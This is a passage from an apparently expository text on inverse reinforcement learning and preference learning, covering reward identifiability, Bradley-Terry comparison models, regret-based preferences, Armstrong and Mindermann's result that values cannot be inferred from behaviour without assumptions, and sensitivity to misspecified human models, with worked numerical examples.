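In the two-state example, f(R) is the behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5, and the flat and uneven rewards belong to the same group. If the machine will also act at 0.5, every reward in the group leads to the same fifty-fifty policy, so the ambiguity does no harm. If it will act at 0.9, the flat reward leads it to choose A 50% of the time and the uneven reward 60% of the time, so the data are not enough to determine its policy.

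The flat and uneven rewards are related by potential shaping, which changes a reward as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any number for each state. In the example, it is −1 for A and 0 for B. Over a long sequence of steps, the potential of each state after the first is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel and only the starting state's potential remains. Every path from a given start therefore gains or loses the same total, and the best policy doesn't change.

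Potential shaping makes it risky to read a learned reward as a list of what someone values. Leaving A has the highest reward in the uneven column. Yet an agent with the rewards in that column and a discount factor of 0.9 prefers to be in A, because staying there gives a reward of −0.193 per step, while going back and forth averages −0.443.

Behaviour can also fit more than one set of values when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose an outing has an even chance of sun or rain. A person might value it at one point in either weather, or at two points in the sun and none in the rain. The average is one point in both cases, so the person would go out equally often. If the chance of rain rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 0.2, and we can't tell from the original behaviour which is right.

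Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned in one environment carries no guarantee in another, however slightly the transition probabilities or the discount factor differ. Their result covers the three standard human models (perfect optimality and two forms of noisy choice). In the two-state example, value gaps of d = 1, d = 500 and d = −500 fit the original fifty-fifty choices equally well. At a discount factor of 0.51, d = 1 barely affects behaviour, but d = 500 would make the agent choose A 99.3% of the time, and d = −500 would make it choose B just as often.

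This is a worst case that requires enormous rewards. A prior that favours moderate rewards would prevent it, but then the prior would be keeping the machine's behaviour sensible, not the demonstrations. The result about transitions also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. Rolland and colleagues ruled that out, observed several experts, and got better results. On a grid where wind pushed the agent, demonstrations from four experts in different winds were never enough to identify the reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was still optimal in a new wind.

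If the environment stays the same, noisy demonstrators reveal enough to rank all policies correctly, provided that they follow the assumed model. Perfect demonstrators reveal which actions are best but, except in trivial cases, not how the remaining policies compare, which matters if the trained machine falls short of the best policy. Skalse and colleagues also find that most kinds of data from the same environment leave similar questions unanswered, so adding comparisons to demonstrations may help less than observing people in a new environment.

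### What comparisons fix

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't affect the fit. If a dataset has 10,000 prompts with one pair of answers each, unlimited votes on those pairs would determine 10,000 differences among 20,000 scores. If the reward model gives a poem 3 points and medical advice for a different prompt 1 point, those scores don't show that people think the poem is better.

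This is harmless for training a chatbot, because the best policy depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare. It would be harmful if the developer used a single cut-off score to filter answers to different prompts.

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if a chain of comparisons connects every answer to every other answer to the same prompt, data that follow the Bradley-Terry model determine all their scores up to one constant. But if people compare the first answer only with the second and the third only with the fourth, no number of votes will show whether the first is better than the third.

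The scale of the scores depends on how noisy the developer assumes people's choices to be. If 73% of people prefer the gentle answer to the blunt one, the usual curve puts the gentle answer one point ahead. If the developer assumed twice as much noise, the same votes would put it two points ahead. The larger gap would change the trained policy even though the ranking stays the same. If the starting model again gives the blunt answer 90% of the time and the penalty β is set to 1, training would reduce that to 77% under the usual assumption and to 55% under the noisier one.

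People's mistakes can make comparisons more informative. If everyone always chose the better option, unlimited comparisons would reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of a win or a 10-point loss. People who make no mistakes prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11. But on average, the gamble is worse than the safe action if the win is worth 9 points and better if it is worth 11.

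If people's choices had Bradley-Terry noise, their error rate would in principle reveal how much the win is worth to them. They would choose the safe outcome over the win 123 times in a million if the win were worth 9 points, and 17 times if it were worth 11. In 10,000 comparisons, however, an investigator would expect about one such error in the first case and probably none in the second. This estimate also depends entirely on the assumed shape of the noise, so a wrong model of the person would distort it.

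Some recent methods collect extra information to determine the scale of the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer both an average score and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine these, since doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice probability the same. The method adds two anchors, each a judgement of whether an answer passes a set threshold. If 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that closed loops of comparisons with known margins can also recover the scale, because the differences in reward around a loop must add up to zero.

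### Answers unlike the data

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. For a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of features, an investigator can calculate beforehand which of these scores the data would determine. The data can show which answer in a new pair scores higher only if the difference in features between the two answers is a weighted sum of the differences in the training pairs.

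In the earlier example about honesty and kindness, every training pair had a difference of (1, 1). These pairs also determine the score gap for a new pair with a difference of (2, 2), which must be twice the known gap. They don't determine the gap for a difference of (1, −1), because it is not a multiple of (1, 1). Plain gradient descent never changes the weights in a direction along which no training pair differs, so the reward model would score the trade-off between honesty and kindness using its initial weights.

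A language model that represents each answer with 4,096 numbers has 4,096 directions to constrain, so 1,000 comparisons leave at least 3,096 of them unconstrained. More comparisons help only if they cover new directions. This calculation is only a rough guide when training adjusts the whole network, because the features then change too. But the general point holds for any reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are meaningful only between answers connected by similar training comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues say that in very different environments, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learner's inductive bias.

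The disagreement Christian and colleagues found over "Love" and "Freedom" would be expected if the preference data contained few comparisons resembling that question. More data of the same kind might not have resolved it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts that human feedback can produce useful policies, but not that the learned reward measures people's welfare, because comparisons identify that reward only partly, and only for the cases they cover. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach as Skalse and colleagues to rewards with several objectives. It first identifies which rewards the comparisons can't distinguish, then examines what the comparisons can still guarantee.

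### What people judge when they compare

When people compare sequences of actions instead of single answers, the learner also needs a theory of what they are judging. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each sequence, a total called the partial return. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a sequence fall short of the best ones available. Where actions have certain outcomes, it is

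regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the total reward that an optimal agent could collect from a state onwards.

Two clips of a car near a brick wall illustrate the difference between partial return and regret. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The speeding car does better on partial return because it hasn't lost any points yet. The car that escaped does better on regret, which also counts where each clip leaves the driver.

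Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the set of optimal policies. Comparisons based on partial return can fail to do so, as in the gamble with the unknown prize and in tasks that can end early. Suppose the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of any two equally long sequences by the same amount, so people's choices between them don't change. But the agent now gains one point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of single steps also can't show how much weight to give future rewards, because the partial return of a single step doesn't involve the discount factor.

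The researchers then tested both models on volunteers. They taught them the rewards in a delivery game, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Guessing would give an average loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the regret model predicted people's choices better, though neither did very well. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, but both models did well with large ones.

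The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder. The choice of preference model hardly matters for chatbots that give single answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the models largely coincide when each comparison involves a single step. The choice matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks and decide when to stop.

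Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried to make people's choices fit the model. They showed volunteers the partial return or regret of each sequence, trained them to judge by one or the other, or reworded the question. Showing the figures and training people both brought their choices close to whichever model the researchers had picked, while rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. Making the learner's assumption true is better than leaving it false, but doing it this way makes the human contribution harder to separate from the learner's, because the developer's theory has shaped the human data.

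### Raters with different standards

Liu, Shi and Sun describe human feedback as varying between annotators. Most reward models ignore this variation. Suppose three quarters of the raters always pick the more honest answer, the rest always pick the kinder one, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. The more honest answer then beats the kinder one 75% of the time. The result would be the same if all the raters shared a mild, noisy preference for honesty, worth 1.1 points. We can't tell from a reward model's score whether it measures how strongly people prefer an answer or how many of them prefer it.

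Recording who cast each vote would separate these explanations, but collecting more anonymous votes from the same crowd would not. If each rater judges two such pairs, raters with fixed standards will make the same kind of choice both times, while raters who share a mild preference will do so only 62.5% of the time. A developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, because the comparisons don't determine that.

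Attention causes a similar problem. A vote close to fifty-fifty may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one of them contains a serious error that few raters noticed. Xing models the log-odds of each choice as

η + β × (difference in reward)

where β here is the amount of attention that the comparison receives, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer shown first. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that β is the same for every pair and, in its simplest form, that η is zero.

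Comparisons can test part of this assumption. If A beats B with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. When the log-odds around such a loop don't add up, no set of scores can fit them. Xing found mismatches beyond sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and attributes them to uneven attention. Disagreement among voters could also produce mismatches, even if everyone reads carefully. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

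Developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to such data, but the result may be badly wrong. In one of Xing's examples, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Majorities prefer A to both B and C, yet the fitted scores put B first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The result also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair.

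Scores can pass the loop test without reflecting considered judgement, since a consistent liking for short answers also passes it perfectly. Xing proves that if the default tendencies can take any value, every ranking of the answers fits the votes equally well. The votes therefore have to be combined with other data, such as how long people took over each choice or where they looked. Using data from a perceptual task, Xing shows that both can add information the choices alone don't contain.

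## When the person's mistakes are unknown as well

The results in the last section all assume that the investigator knows the rule that turns a person's values into choices. People procrastinate and misjudge odds, and nobody has a complete list of their mistakes. A known mistake can even help an investigator infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so an investigator learns nothing about the rewards from the behaviour. An optimistic person in the same position takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, so the choice shows which reward is larger. But the investigator can draw that conclusion only after deciding that the person is an optimist.

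Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals when the values and the mistakes are both unknown. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and p is the planner, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. Rohin Shah, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020), adds that it also takes in the environment, so a single planner covers every situation the person might face. A pair fits the observed policy π if

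p(R) = π

The human model of the earlier sections is the learner's guess at p.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives, which proves the theorem. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward, and it rules out only planners that could never produce π.

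Although it helped a lot when the planner was known, observing the person in more environments may not help here, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the person doesn't get around the theorem either, because their answers are part of their behaviour, and treating those answers as honest and well informed is an assumption about the planner.

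In Bayesian terms, the missing piece is a prior over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Suppose a woman goes running every day, and an investigator considers only two rewards (she likes running or she dislikes it) and two planners (she does what she likes or she does what she dislikes). Her running fits liking with the sensible planner and disliking with the perverse one. If the investigator gives the sensible planner a 99% prior probability, the running favours liking by 99 to 1. At 50%, it favours neither, and a thousand more runs would not change that.

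The same problem affects comparisons between a chatbot's answers. If a developer reversed the sign of every score in a Bradley-Terry model and assumed that raters tend to pick the answer they value less, the model would fit the votes exactly as well. That assumption is very unlikely to hold for raters in general, but milder versions are plausible. When raters favour confident answers, the votes alone can't show whether they value confidence or mistake it for accuracy.

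### Four readings of one morning

Suppose Maya sets an alarm for six every evening so that she can go running, and every morning she turns it off and goes back to sleep. A friend would probably say that she wants to run but gives in to the warm bed. Suppose a run is worth two points to her and the extra sleep one, but she triples the value of anything she can have immediately. In the evening, both are in the future, so she values the run more and sets the alarm. At six, the sleep is worth three points and the run still two, so she stays in bed.

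Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because each is built mechanically from the behaviour. The table applies them to Maya.

| Reading | How she chooses | What she values | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | She does the same things whatever she values | Nothing | Anything, since every outcome scores zero |
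| Greedy planner | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for setting the alarm and one for sleeping on | Preserve both habits |
| Double negative | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for each of the same two actions | Leave the alarm unset and get her out of bed |
| The friend's | She plans well but overvalues what is immediate | Two points for a run, one for extra sleep | Help her get up |

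All four readings predict the same evenings and mornings. If Maya turns out to get up promptly when she has a flight to catch, the friend will say that missing a flight is worse than losing sleep. The greedy reading just adds a point for getting up on flight days. The friend might have predicted this, but the greedy reading could not have. In ordinary life, that is a good reason to prefer the friend's reading. Armstrong and Mindermann remove this advantage by assuming complete knowledge of her policy. They ask whether the correct reward would follow once nothing was left to predict.

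### At least half of the worst possible loss

If the machine cannot learn the reward, it might still look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well under all the candidate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work for machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to planners, because an unknown planner distorts the evidence about a person's values much as a faulty sensor does.

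The measure is again regret, here a policy's shortfall from the best possible total reward. The proof pairs every reward with its reverse. Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the best possible total is 9 and the worst is 1. In the reversed version, a step worth r becomes worth 1 − r, so a policy that earns G in the original earns 10 − G in the reverse. The best total there is also 9. The two regrets are therefore

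9 − G and 9 − (10 − G) = G − 1

and they always add up to 8, the largest regret possible in this task. At least one of them must be 4 or more. In general, for any policy the machine adopts, some reward makes its regret at least half of the maximum.

A machine that earned exactly 5 would achieve this limit, with a regret of 4 under both versions. One that maximised the original reward would have no regret if that reward was right and a regret of 8 if it was wrong, so acting confidently on an inferred reward has twice the worst-case regret of the most cautious policy. If the reversed reward has a probability of one in a million, the confident policy is clearly better on average, but that probability has to come from a prior because both versions fit the evidence equally well.

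A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little novelty in this part because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. The reviewer thought the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Many impossibility results of this kind disappear when the learner prefers simple hypotheses, as scientists do when two theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A prior based on K typically halves a hypothesis's plausibility for each extra bit in its shortest program. One might hope this favours the friend's reading over the contrived ones.

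Their argument against this starts with any pair that fits the behaviour. A program that produces the pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy one, they are to give a point to whatever action the policy takes and then choose the action with the most points. If all these instructions together take at most c bits, then

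K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the simplest. So the degenerate pairs are always within c bits of the simplest explanation.

Reversing a sensible pair is just as cheap. Define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and two minus signs have turned a sensible explanation into its opposite. For Maya, the reversed pair makes a run worth minus two points and extra sleep minus one, and a machine that believed it would keep her in bed.

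Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't help much, according to an appendix to the paper. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, and the other two degenerate pairs can nearly match it if the planner can inspect the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could balance the halves by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

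### What is proved and what is argued

The theorem that every reward fits every policy needs no assumptions about people, and neither does the result on regret. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the friend's reading and every other pair takes millions of characters to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations are short, but they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no accepted definition. A less contrived language might have a theory of human psychology built in, which would make the friend's reading much shorter. The language's designer would then have supplied that theory as part of the prior.

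The size of c matters too. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a difference of twenty bits amounts to odds of about a million to one, even between programs a million bits long. A program that is nearly the simplest can therefore be very improbable, which weakens any argument that treats comparable complexity as a tie. The NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft asked for upper bounds on c for a similar reason. The weakness matters less for reversed pairs, because the theorem leaves open which of the two is shorter. "Choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" take about the same number of symbols, and whether the small difference favours running or sleeping depends on how someone happened to write the program.

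A simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs only if the sensible reading is much more complex than Maya's behaviour itself. If the sensible reading were the shortest way of generating her behaviour, any program for the greedy pair would have to contain it, plus a few instructions, and the prior would favour the sensible reading. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible reading is much more complex, but they have not proved it, and their arguments are mostly qualitative.

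One argument is that biases contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include the size of every such effect, while the degenerate pairs have no comparable detail about bias. This shows that the sensible reading is complex, but the argument works only if the reading is more complex than human behaviour, which is itself enormously complex.

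The variation in people's judgements is better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers know the same behaviour and divide it differently into values and mistakes, at least one of them is using information that isn't in the behaviour. But the amount of extra information could be small. The online post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes six combinations of tastes and biases that would lead someone to make the same bids for chocolate. In one, an irrelevant number or a flattering description distorts the bid, and in another the person really enjoys chocolate more when it has a nicer description. Picking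 the true combination takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information beyond the bids themselves. A hundred unrelated cases like this would take about 258 bits, but far fewer would be enough if the same few biases explained them all.

Their remaining argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating values from mistakes. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because many simple rules took a long time to find. The conjecture still seems likely to be true, mainly because of the disagreement between observers. The NeurIPS reviewer also expected the central claim to hold and found their explanation convincing after reading their reply, but wanted more rigorous support.

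### Why people can read one another

People make this kind of inference all the time, and they often agree. Most of Maya's acquaintances would side with her friend. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The impossibility theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

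People's agreement can be evidence of shared assumptions, and their disagreement evidence of complexity, if the shared assumptions settle easy cases and leave hard ones open. This matches everyday experience. But agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, because everyone in a culture could mistake the same bias for a value.

A language model can have such assumptions too, because its pretraining text is full of people interpreting each other. That text may be enough for the model to read Maya the way her friend does. If so, the interpretation comes from the model's prior.

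### Learning the planner from data

An obvious response is to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with twelve types of simulated people moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted or misjudged risks, and others gave in to nearby temptations, much as Maya does. Half of the types also had random noise in their choices. The researchers used a neural network as the planner, trained it to reproduce the demonstrations, and adjusted the rewards until its output matched each person's behaviour. They scored each method by the true reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

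They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who always maximises one reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its opposite. So they tried two further assumptions separately. One version of the method had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks and learned the planner from those. The other had no true rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal, so it first trained the network on simulated optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

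| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People choose optimally | 67.0% |
| Better actions are exponentially more likely | 79.7% |
| Some goals are known | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal | 85–86% |
| Neither known goals nor near-optimality, with planner and reward trained together | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem, because the method that predicted behaviour best learned rewards that were almost worthless. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions 72% of the time, compared with about 63% for the versions that started near optimality. An investigator who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen this one.

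Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes because the neural network planned imperfectly. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the learned planners reached about 87%. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise. But across all twelve types of demonstrator, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, worse than both learning methods, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. No real people took part, so the study can't show how well either assumption describes them.

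The assumption that goals are known is the easier one to check. An investigator can create tasks with known goals by paying volunteers for points, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery game. The investigator can then learn the planner from half of the tasks and test it on the rest. This test still assumes that the volunteers care more about the money than about, say, finishing early, and that people make the same mistakes outside the game. Shah and colleagues consider the second assumption a strong one, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

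Behaviour alone cannot confirm that people are close to optimal, because the distance from optimal depends on the unknown reward. Maya, for example, is far from optimal on her friend's reading but perfectly optimal on the greedy one. A stricter version of the idea accepts a reward only if it is much simpler than the behaviour and the behaviour serves it well. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, and an investigator could in principle check both conditions. But meeting them doesn't establish that the person values the simple reward, and someone with a serious and persistent weakness might fail the test altogether.

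### People who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent proposal, assumes that people's mistakes fade with experience. It considers cases such as a film service whose user is still finding out which genres they like, and compares two assumptions about such a person.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A machine can then do nearly as well as the person by treating their most recent choice in each situation as the best one. But it cannot learn how much they value the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers might love thrillers and hate comedies, or like both equally, and their regret would be zero either way.

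The stronger assumption is that the person's estimates of the rewards become accurate and that the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, with a known level of noise. The machine can then calculate the gaps between rewards from the logarithms of the choice frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on this method's error. If the person learns at a typical rate, the average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices would make it about ten times smaller.

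An investigator can't test either assumption by watching the person. Checking that regret is shrinking requires knowing the reward. The investigator can see whether choice frequencies settle down, but any set of frequencies above zero fits the exponential rule for some reward, so the frequencies could never contradict it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the rule doesn't represent people's limited ability to reason, because following it exactly would require perfect estimates of the value of every action. After Maya has slept in for ten years, both assumptions would imply that she prefers to sleep, which is wrong if her friend is right.

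### Looking inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing.

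If an investigator could see the procedure in Alice's head, it would matter whether her estimate of winning came from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this only works if the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no labelled variables. An investigator could partly check a label by showing Alice that Bob holds the winning cards and seeing whether the supposed estimate fell to zero. But even a confirmed estimate only shows what Alice believes about who will win. To infer that she wants the money, the investigator still has to assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

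## How a wrong model of the person changes the inferred values

Behaviour alone can't reveal how a person's values turn into choices, so anyone who infers values from behaviour has to assume a human model. An investigator can still measure how much the result depends on that assumption by fitting the same recorded behaviour several times, each time with a different plausible human model or a different prior over rewards. The investigator then compares the inferred rewards and, more importantly, the policies a machine would follow if it pursued them. Because the behaviour is the same in every fit, any spread in the results is a prior effect. Repeating one of the fits with other people's behaviour gives a data effect for comparison.

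### What one refusal implies

The usual human model is noisy rationality, under which a person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after the action if they choose well from then on, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Short-sightedness means either a low discount factor or a plan that ignores everything beyond the next few steps. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. With k = 1, the first step of waiting halves a reward's value, while the eleventh reduces the remaining value by only about 8%. People who discount this way may change their minds as a reward gets closer, as Maya does between the evening and the morning. Exponential discounting, which the earlier sections used with discount factor γ, is the only kind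 that never causes such reversals.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits, worth 30, arrive a step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone deciding whether to join. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Three people with these same values can therefore act differently. One who doesn't foresee the change in preference joins but never exercises, one who foresees it never joins, and one who sticks to the original plan regardless joins and exercises.

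Now suppose an investigator sees a person decline to join, knows the costs, and has to infer the benefits, B. A patient person, who doesn't discount at all, would decline if B were less than the total cost of 17. A hyperbolic discounter without foresight would decline if −1 − 16/2 + B/3 were negative, which happens when B is less than 27. One with foresight would decline if they expected to skip the exercise, which happens when B is less than 32. The last two columns of the table give the average of B if the investigator initially treats every value from 0 to 40, or from 10 to 40, as equally likely.

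| Human model | Benefits that fit the refusal | Average, prior 0–40 | Average, prior 10–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Below 17 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Hyperbolic, without foresight | Below 27 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| Hyperbolic, with foresight | Below 32 | 16 | 21 |

A machine that gives equal weight to the present and the future should sign the person up if the average benefit exceeds 17. It would do so in only two of the six cases. Changing either the human model or the reward prior can reverse the recommendation, even though the person makes the same decision in all six cases.

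Observing more behaviour would help. If the person joined and then went home, only the hyperbolic discounter without foresight would fit, and B would have to be between 27 and 32. But a noisily rational person might do the same by mistake at one of the two steps.

Knowing exactly how the person discounts future rewards may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate prove this for tasks that end within a fixed number of steps and in which the person has some influence over where they end up. For every reward in these tasks, another reward produces the same noisy behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the person's discounting and exponential discounting reduce the value of a reward delayed by one step by the same factor. So a machine that plans more consistently than the person it learned from may need information that the person's behaviour doesn't contain.

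### How far a small error can spread

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong an inferred reward is using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank. They remove potential shaping from the true and inferred rewards, along with any shifts between chance outcomes that leave the average unchanged. Then they scale what remains of each reward to a length of one and halve the distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

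Suppose someone repeatedly chooses among three films worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Subtracting the average leaves (1, 0, −1), and scaling to unit length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). A learner that swapped the top two films would get (0, 0.71, −0.71), which is 0.5 away from the true values. Any reward that distinguishes between policies is also 0.5 away from one under which all policies are equally good.

By this measure, very small errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the reward. A noisily rational person with β = 1 who values option A 0.01 points above option B picks A 50.25% of the time. With the opposite values, they pick it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted choices can therefore reverse the inferred values, giving a distance of 1. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping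 with the same tiny preference on top. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

They also prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by about 0.5 or more. Suppose a detour gains 900 points now and loses 1,000 at the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two amounts cancel, but at 0.91 the detour has a net loss of 10 points. A person who discounts at 0.91 avoids the detour, and a learner that assumes 0.9 has to attribute this to a dislike that the person doesn't have. A wrong value of β doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the reward.

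Noisy rationality looks better if the machine needs only the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner using this model finds the best policy as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The learner must also have the right discount factor and transition probabilities. A learner that assumes perfect choices doesn't have the same tolerance for errors in its model of the person. On her friend's reading, Maya, who sleeps through her alarm every morning, doesn't meet the noisy model's conditions, because the action she takes most often isn't the best one for her.

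### Why better models can still help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too found a bad worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts in every state, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person's action probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, for example by being far more likely to steer at 10.3 degrees than at 10.2 or 10.4.

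Hong and colleagues then add two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, means roughly that if raising a reward parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under these assumptions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence is the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the choices the model predicts from the true reward, and c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error. For short-sighted people, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor.

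The limit can still be loose. In a noisy choice between two options with β = 1, c can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the preferred option. If the investigator allows preferences strong enough for p to reach 0.99, c is at most 0.0099 and the limit is at least 202 times the divergence.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grids, where the learner had to infer the value of reaching a goal from the behaviour of people who were short-sighted or underestimated their chance of slipping. They also used a moon-landing game in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then moved the learner's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position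 shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging, but each step mixed in more of the players' actual behaviour, so a researcher who corrects one bias and introduces another can't count on the same improvement.

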